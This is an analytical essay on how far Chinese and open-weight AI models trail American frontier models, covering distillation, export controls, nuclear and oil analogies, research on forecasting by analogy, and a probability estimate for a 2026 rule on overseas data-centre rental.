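DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Anyone could download both. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek's success cut the value of American technology stocks by $1 trillion.

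Much of the shock came from a cost figure. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to

2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek said that its figure left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Both figures can be right, because DeepSeek's covers a single training run and SemiAnalysis's covers the chips that made it possible. A newcomer would need to spend something closer to the larger sum, while an established laboratory repeating a published method could spend much less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost of using R1 at about a thirtieth of that of OpenAI's o1.

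Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama as the world's most popular open model family in September 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), and many of the companies using Chinese open models were Western. A timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists eight main open-model releases from 2023 and 2024, two of them Chinese, and ten since then, nine of them Chinese.

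Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the model matched a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

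The growing lag makes a single number misleading. If an open model is 64 days behind when it comes out, and the next one as close to the leaders follows 100 days later, the average lag in between is

64 + 100 / 2 = 114 days

or nearly four months. An optimist can quote the lag on release day and a pessimist the lag just before the next release.

### How large the gap is

Researchers have measured the gap with many other tests. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of them in its Capabilities Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. The main sources on hacking are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions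 from tests with secret ones.

| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
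| Assembling IKEA furniture from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests (same source) | 2026 | 8–10 months |

Nearly every estimate of the gap is under a year. The gap is larger on private tests, which suggests that some open models do well on public tests partly because their developers prepared for the questions. The smallest figures in the table therefore probably understate the gap.

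Converting scores into months is also less exact than it looks. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points along with its four-month lag. But the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points would take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The two results differ because progress comes in jumps. When Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, it scored 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both groups of models and measure the distance between them. Raschka instead looks for the first closed model that matched or beat the open one. This tends to make the lag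 look shorter, because a smooth line would have crossed that score earlier.

The gap between countries differs slightly from the gap between open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The average includes 2023, when Chinese developers were much further behind.

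Percentages are the least useful measure of the AI gap between the US and China because they depend on which tests are used. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. Later that month the testing firm Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks to its main index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where its 47 points were 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2's 65, according to figures that Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, cited on 凤凰网.

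Studies disagree even on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The comparison of public and private tests found that the gap was smallest when R1 was released in January 2025 and has been wider since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, found that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a similar trend line that June and concluded, half in jest, that the gap would disappear around 3 December, but Raschka measured it at 93 days on that date.

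### How models spread

Developers catch up by four main routes, and secrecy stops only some of them.

**Published methods.** Google published the transformer, and DeepSeek described how it had trained R1. Each paper saved other laboratories experiments.

A company that downloads a model's released weights can use the model immediately or adapt it for a new purpose. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American and Chinese developers now borrow from each other, and that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese models.

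In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using false accounts to do it with Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* lists allegations of more than 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

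Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent.

Distillation's contribution is hard to measure. The counts come from Anthropic, and the Chinese companies have not confirmed them in detail. SCSP, a think tank Schmidt founded, acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate copying from Chinese engineers' own work. On its chart of Epoch's index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, before the campaigns Anthropic has described, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Distillation may also have contributed to the earlier narrowing, since OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of it at the time.

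American companies are now trying to block the practice, which should give a better idea of how important it is, although tighter chip controls arrived at about the same time and make its effect harder to isolate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the two together could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think the current gap matters less for policy than how far China could advance without American models, chips and secrets. A small gap today might widen if there were less to copy, or close if American companies slowed down and Chinese developers could keep going on their own.

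### A copied file and a copied bomb

Nuclear knowledge also spread through people. The engineer A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with centrifuge designs. Pakistan still needed about a decade to build the plants and enrich enough uranium for a weapon, and every further bomb needed more uranium.

A model's weights are the finished product. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. If each takes half a byte, the file is

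2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

and an ordinary fast office connection of one gigabit a second can copy it in about three hours. The original owner still has the model, and the new one can make more copies. The owner cannot take them back either. AISI points out that once a company releases a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

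The motives for sharing also differ. No government has published a working bomb design, but companies give AI models away to win customers, attract engineers or weaken a competitor. The Chinese and US governments have both allowed this. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Model weights spread much more evenly than the ability to run them at scale. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading Kimi K3 would take 18 chips. A medium-sized company could rent that many, but serving millions of people takes far more.

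### What the leading companies keep

Raschka's dates cover only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real gap is probably larger than the measured one. The gap may matter most in hacking. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that China's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released in June 2026, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, in two closed models. It cautions that its 4-to-7-month estimate does not show how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

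Some companies that once favoured openness have also become more cautious. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the companies' own services. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expects the long-run gap between open and closed models to depend more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

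The models that companies do release can still cause a lot of damage. Epoch AI found in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A six-month lag helps defenders if they use it to repair their systems, but it is far shorter than the lead that the first owners of nuclear weapons had.

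### Whether use matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain economically because American manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Ding attributes much of this adoption to education, since the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers as well as a scientific elite.

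Ding expects the process to take decades, as it did with electricity. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories made their big productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and work around electric motors. On this view, a lead of a few months in AI models should have little effect on national power. A country with many competent AI engineers should do better, and Ding thinks the United States has the advantage there.

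Ordinary people have taken up AI much faster than that. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 16 percent of the world's population had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. The share was 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent in the United States, which ranked 24th despite having the leading models. The US ranking supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and using it.

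But Ding's idea of adoption requires more than trying a chatbot. In an American government survey at the start of 2026, fewer than a fifth of firms said they used AI in their business, even counting light use. Few firms can have reorganised their work around AI, so business adoption still looks gradual. The limits of earlier models may have been part of the reason. SemiAnalysis found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do economically valuable work, whereas R1 could do little.

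Military use is one of two developments that fit the theory less well, because a small group of users can matter a great deal there. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that the Pentagon's Maven system used about 20 billion tokens on its busiest days in the war with Iran and helped planners select over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Only about 80,000 heavy civilian users would use that many tokens in a day. Ding's theory is about economic power, so this is more a limit on its scope than evidence against it.

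AI companies also use their own models to build the next ones. Qi cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because of this. If that continues, the inventor of a model will also be its first and most intensive user, and a lead of a few months could grow into a longer one. METR's estimate is uncertain, and open models have so far stayed within months of the leading ones.

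### Scoring the two comparisons

| Forecast | Outcome verdict | Mechanism verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers will find it much harder to compete (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) | Did not happen on most tests by December 2026 | Failed because DeepSeek and others found the methods and published them |
| The United States is two or three years ahead of China (Schmidt, May 2024) | Did not happen: the gap since 2023 has not exceeded 14 months | Failed because Chinese developers could build on published work |
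| Without millions of chips, China will lack the most powerful AI (Amodei, January 2025) | Not yet due | None to judge yet |
| Closed developers have no lasting defence (Sernau, May 2023) | Partly happened | Sound for older abilities, weaker for the newest |
| Llama will lead the industry from 2025 (Zuckerberg, July 2024) | Did not happen | Failed because free copies did not pay for the most expensive training |
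| Controls will not stop AI from spreading (Horowitz and Kahn, June 2025) | Happened | Largely sound, though chips still limit use at scale |
| Wide adoption will matter more than invention (Ding, 2024) | Not yet due | Partly right so far: use and invention have separated, except inside AI companies |

Schmidt described a lead of two or three years as it stood at the time, but anyone who planned around it was assuming it would last. The assessment of Zuckerberg's mechanism is a judgement about Meta's incentives, and weaker models from Meta's own laboratory also played a part.

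Horowitz and Kahn also made a less accurate prediction, that states would have much less reason to accumulate chips if open models were good enough for most purposes. Good open models arrived, but demand for chips kept growing. A free model gives people more reason to buy computing power, as a free operating system once gave them more reason to buy computers.

For countries other than the United States and China, Späth thinks the spread of open models matters more than the race to build the most advanced ones. These countries can get capable AI within months without training it themselves, as long as Chinese and American companies keep publishing their models. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) found that in earlier generations of computing, too, use spread widely while production stayed concentrated. AI production is concentrated by country, since nearly all the leading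 developers are American or Chinese. It is less concentrated by company. Gul counts dozens of serious Chinese developers, any of which might publish a model that the others would prefer to sell.

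## Which habits of comparison misled, and which helped

Forecasters who expected AI models to stay as scarce as nuclear weapons overlooked how easily people can copy a file. Most of the failed forecasts in these nine cases broke down at a similarly basic step, and seven errors recur:

- Trusting the popular memory of a resource over its record. People who warned of an OPEC of computing power took it for granted that OPEC's members keep to their quotas, which they rarely have.
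- Treating a manufactured good as a deposit. American executives compared memory chips to crude oil, but Japanese firms had to win their lead again with each generation of chips.
- Confusing a stock with a flow. The commentator who expected China's chip plants to collapse in October 2022 forgot that installed machines keep running.
- Inferring control from importance. Data was important to AI, but China had no way to keep the useful kinds from American developers. Ding and Dafoe give wheat as an example of an asset that is important without being strategic.
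- Fixing on one input. Groves watched uranium ore and underrated Soviet engineers, and regulators who measure only training compute miss better algorithms.
- Ignoring the substitution that denial provokes. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the officials behind the 2022 chip rule underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.
- Treating companies and states as one actor. Some American officials assumed that whatever raised Nvidia's sales would also strengthen American AI.

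The last error came partly from a comparison with 5G mobile networks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that other countries bought Huawei's equipment because the United States could not put together a package to export. A commentary in AI Frontiers replied that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, while a company that buys Nvidia's chips can run any model on them. Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 models they produced in 2024. Selling more chips therefore helps Nvidia but may also help the competitors of American model developers. The American government is also divided, as its internal dispute over the November 2026 rule showed.

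The most damaging mistake was probably misjudging how quickly substitutes would appear, because it affected nearly every failed forecast about a monopoly or a cut-off. Groves did not expect the Soviet Union to find other uranium ore so soon, while those who dismissed China's hold on rare earths in 2025 expected new refineries much too soon. Forecasters who have learned only that "substitutes always appear" will underestimate how long they take.

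### Few suppliers and no quick substitute

One narrow claim might explain what the better forecasts got right: a supplier has leverage if it has few competitors and its customers have no quick substitute, but only until they find one. The table applies this claim to the nine cases.

| Case | Few suppliers? | Quick substitute? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese memory chips | Yes | No: new makers took years | Japan never tried a cut-off |
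| Data for language models | No | Yes | No leverage for China |
| Cloud computing | Yes | No: customers must rewrite software | High returns for Amazon and Microsoft |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | No | A delay of some months for Chinese developers |
| Refined rare earths | Yes | No | American concessions in 2025 |
| A cartel of chip-making states | Yes | No | No cartel, because members had little to gain |
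| Electricity in the Gulf | No | Partly: other countries can host data centres | Access to chips, but only in return for large concessions |
| Uranium ore in the 1940s | Yes | Not at first, but new deposits within about four years | A short American monopoly on the bomb |
| AI models | No | Usually within months | Only a short lead for the best models |

The claim fits most of these cases, but the Japanese and cartel cases show that it leaves out two conditions. A supplier must also be free to refuse customers and have something to gain from refusing. The fit is weak evidence because the claim came from these same cases, and anyone who fills in the table in December 2026 already knows how they turned out.

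"Until they find one" is also too vague to use as a forecast, because it covers about four years for uranium ore and more than 15 years for rare earths. Someone who predicts leverage "for a limited time" can hardly be wrong unless they also say how long.

Few of the successful forecasters reasoned this way. Robert Noyce predicted Japan's share of the memory market from its share in colour televisions. Bush and Conant thought that any country with good scientists could build a bomb within a few years. Goodman and colleagues looked at how buyers could get fast computers through dealers or upgrade slower ones. Horowitz and Kahn expected expertise to spread regardless of export controls. These forecasters all paid attention to what the other side could make, buy or learn. They spent less effort on how valuable the resource was, which was usually obvious. The narrow claim summarises that approach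 reasonably well for questions about a cut-off, but it doesn't apply to a question like Noyce's.

### Research on reasoning by analogy

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, helps explain why poor comparisons can be convincing. According to Gentner, people who use an analogy well carry over the relations between things and ignore most features of the things themselves. An atom resembles the solar system because a light body circles a heavier one that attracts it. It doesn't matter that the sun is hot and yellow. The best analogies carry over several relations that form a chain of causes. With oil, a seller withholds supplies, the customer cannot get them elsewhere, and the customer gives way. With data, the chain usually breaks at the second step because the customer can get supplies elsewhere, however many other features data and oil share.

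Gentner and colleagues later tested which analogies come to mind. Participants read a set of stories, then some days later read new ones and wrote down any earlier story they were reminded of. They mostly remembered stories with similar characters and settings. But when they compared the stories side by side, they judged those with the same causal structure better matches. This suggests that the first analogy a forecaster thinks of may not be the one they would choose after comparing several.

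In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used documents and interviews to study how American officials decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send in ground troops. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports his conclusion that most of the early decisions in the war rested on forecasts drawn from analogies. The most influential analogy was Korea, where American troops had saved the South but China had joined the war after they advanced north. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu was a better guide, but other officials replied that the United States was not France. Khong has good evidence of how analogies shaped the choice between options, but a study of one war cannot show how often forecasts from analogies come true.

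In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then to list the likenesses and differences between the present and any past case they were tempted to cite. One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976, when officials remembered the pandemic of 1918 and the government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. The case histories make the advice plausible, but Neustadt and May did not test whether officials who followed it made better forecasts.

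To test forecasting by analogy, Green and Armstrong sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised so that few people would recognise them, with three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others listed similar cases they knew of, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast.

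The unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 28 percent. The forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The number of analogies made a large difference:

| Analogies the expert could think of | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |

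A single analogy was therefore barely better than none. Green and Armstrong suspect that people usually look for one case that supports their view and then stop. In their example, American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by analogy with the British port of Milford Haven, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

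The experts also made poor use of their own lists of analogies. In 22 cases, their predictions differed from what the analogies implied. They were right in 25 percent of those cases, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45 percent.

These results warrant caution because the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who could think of several similar cases may have understood the conflict better. Some evidence against that explanation is that people with at least five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly worse than people with less. Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. This is the most widely repeated figure but also the least reliable, because it is based on only 23 forecasts. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* later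 gave 60 percent as the result for structured analogies in general.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested a simpler version of the method on business students in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, and it did less well. The students estimated how much of its scientific programme a disguised space mission had achieved, choosing from five ranges. About 23 percent were right unaided, and 27 percent were right after listing analogies. When small groups discussed their analogies, 57 percent of the groups were right. But there were only about eight groups, they had two hours and an internet connection, and the students had already seen the problem. Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration, so it is unclear whether group discussion helps.

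It is unclear how far these findings apply to the geopolitics of computing. The closest of the eight conflicts was a dispute over water, in which one country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. Structured analogies produced correct forecasts in 11 of 12 cases (92 percent), against 4 of 8 (50 percent) for unaided judgement, but the samples were small. The experts also chose from a short list of outcomes to a single dispute. Someone forecasting the effect of chip controls has to define the outcomes first, then wait years while both governments change their policies. Few people have direct experience of several embargoes to draw on. The finding most likely to apply is that one analogy is not enough, since most of the famous forecasts about data and chips used only one.

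Green and Armstrong also retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows why it helps to consider several cases. Kahneman's team expected to finish designing a school course in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an experienced curriculum designer, about similar projects. The designer recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that none had finished in under seven years, and Kahneman's own team ended up taking eight years.

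### What a weak analogy is still good for

Many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are not trying to forecast anything. Hatz found that the 43 works used the comparison to supply concepts, warn against failed policies and open bold proposals to discussion. None of these three uses depends on a close likeness between AI and nuclear weapons.

Deterrence has been a useful concept to borrow. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled the threat of sabotage they describe on mutual assured destruction and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction". A borrowed concept can also be useful where it fits badly. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses outside weapons. These scholars could explain how AI differs partly because the concept of an arms race was already well developed.

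Researchers have drawn different lessons from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international nuclear control. Some conclude from its failure that a rival will reject any scheme that seems to lock in another country's lead. Others note that governments seriously discussed handing control of the technology to an international body between 1944 and 1951, and argue that equally ambitious proposals for AI deserve a hearing.

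A forecasting score is no use for judging an analogy that supplies a concept or a proposal. Later events can't show whether a concept is right, and a proposal may be worth discussing even if no government adopts it. But warnings usually contain a conditional forecast. Anyone who cites the Baruch Plan as a warning is predicting that China will refuse an inspection scheme that preserves an American lead, and later events can show whether that is true.

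Hatz's defence is persuasive for research, where writers have room to list the differences, but less so for slogans. Someone who hears only that chips are the new uranium will probably take away a prediction as well as a concept. Hatz also notes that researchers have moved from comparing AI with the 1940s to comparing it with later arms control, and suggests that the most relevant period may change faster than they can study it.

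### Chinese access to compute at the end of 2027

Analysts can apply these lessons to the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres by forecasting whether it will reduce Chinese companies' access to compute by the end of 2027.

A claim that something reduces China's supply of compute requires a baseline. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that supply at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, including those China rents abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas compute makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent by 2027.

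Suppose that China had 100 units of compute in 2026 and would have had 200 at the end of 2027 without the rule, 32 percent of them rented. If the rule does not affect the chips that China holds at home, the possibilities look like this:

| At the end of 2027 | At home | Rented abroad | Total | Change from no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 136 | 64 | 200 | |
| Rented share stays at 23% | 136 | 41 | 177 | −12% |
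| Half of the expected rental survives | 136 | 32 | 168 | −16% |
| All rental ends | 136 | 0 | 136 | −32% |

China has more compute than in 2026 in every row, so a report that its total had grown would not show that the rule had failed. Even if all rental ended, the total would shrink only if the compute at home grew by less than

23 / 77 ≈ 30 percent

A testable forecast is therefore that *rented overseas compute will make up less than 23 percent of China's total on 31 December 2027*. On the assumptions above, China would then have at least 12 percent less compute than it would have had otherwise. The forecast also matches the rule's purpose, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as stopping companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions. The forecaster should name in advance whose estimate will be used to judge the result, since Chinese companies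 have reason to hide what they rent.

Oil is a better guide to rented compute than it was to chips, because rented compute is a flow. When an operator closes an account, the customer's work stops that day. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit need a licence by 17 February 2027, so a forecaster reasoning from oil would expect a sharp fall in supply that spring. Chinese companies might then find other operators and pay more, much as the countries embargoed in 1973 got oil from other sellers. But those sellers were free to supply them. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers American-origin chips even inside foreign-made equipment, and it also applies when an owner later changes what a data centre is used for. That is closer to 1941, when Japan's main suppliers all stopped selling.

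Inspectors can find large uranium plants more easily than small or disguised ones. Comparing chips to uranium therefore suggests that legal rental would fall and stay low, while some Chinese companies hid behind front companies, as investigators suspect happened with Megaspeed. It also suggests that denial would push Beijing to make more of its own chips, but not in time to fill the gap by the end of 2027. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei does not plan to have a chip that matches the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

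**Reasoning from the supercomputers of the 1990s.** Buyers then got round the limits by linking machines that were each below the threshold. This would be hard to repeat. If China rents 23 percent of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, that is about 640,000, and a data centre can provide about 760 without a licence. Replacing the rented compute would take

640,000 / 760 ≈ 840 data centres

and their operators could not link them to train one large model. The other lesson of the 1990s is more relevant. American companies pressed Washington to raise the thresholds, and it did so repeatedly. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster has already singled out the limit, and the way officials add up linked sites, as issues for the industry to raise.

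| Comparison | Expected course of rental | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Falls sharply, then partly recovers at a higher price | Chinese customers pay more than others for the same chips, often in new countries |
| Uranium | Legal rental stays low and hidden rental grows | Few licences, and prosecutions over disguised ownership |
| 1990s supercomputers | Recovers legally | Washington raises the limit or adds exemptions |

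Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases, licences for Chinese tenants, and whether American cloud companies take over the empty space. A fall in Malaysian imports early in 2027 would fit all three comparisons, so it would not help to choose between them. Licences and the text of the final rule would help much more.

Export controls have one gap that none of the comparisons would have revealed. They do not cover chip sales to American companies operating in the United States, so the Commerce Department has few means of limiting remote access to data centres there, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. Chinese companies might therefore rent more compute in America. A bill before Congress would bring some of this access under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

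The largest uncertainty is whether Washington will keep and enforce the rule. Before November, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the government might have left cloud access open partly to keep leverage for later, and the trade truce with China runs out on 10 January. Recent export restrictions are a better guide to this than oil or uranium. Of seven major ones between October 2022 and September 2025, four have stayed largely in force:

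- the original chip controls
- the tightening of October 2023
- the limits on high-bandwidth memory
- the foundry rule.

Washington withdrew or suspended the AI Diffusion Rule, the ban on the H20 and the extension of its blacklist to subsidiaries, each within about four months of introducing it. That leaves four of the seven restrictions on this list, or 57 percent. The Trump administration reversed both of the listed restrictions that it had introduced itself, which is a reason to lower that figure, but support in Congress for tighter controls is a reason to raise it.

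A reasonable estimate is a 60 percent chance that the rule stays in force and officials enforce it through 2027. If they do, the rented share will probably fall below 23 percent, say with a probability of 80 percent, because Chinese companies have few other places to rent advanced chips. If they do not, lenders and landlords may still be wary of Chinese tenants, so the chance is perhaps 15 percent. Together these give

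0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.54

or slightly better than even. The three inputs are judgements, and someone who thought the rule had only a 40 percent chance of surviving would get 41 percent.

Even if the share falls as forecast, the rule may not be the cause. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and turned away most of the H200s it could have had. It might also tell them to stop renting American chips abroad, which would lower the share even without the rule.
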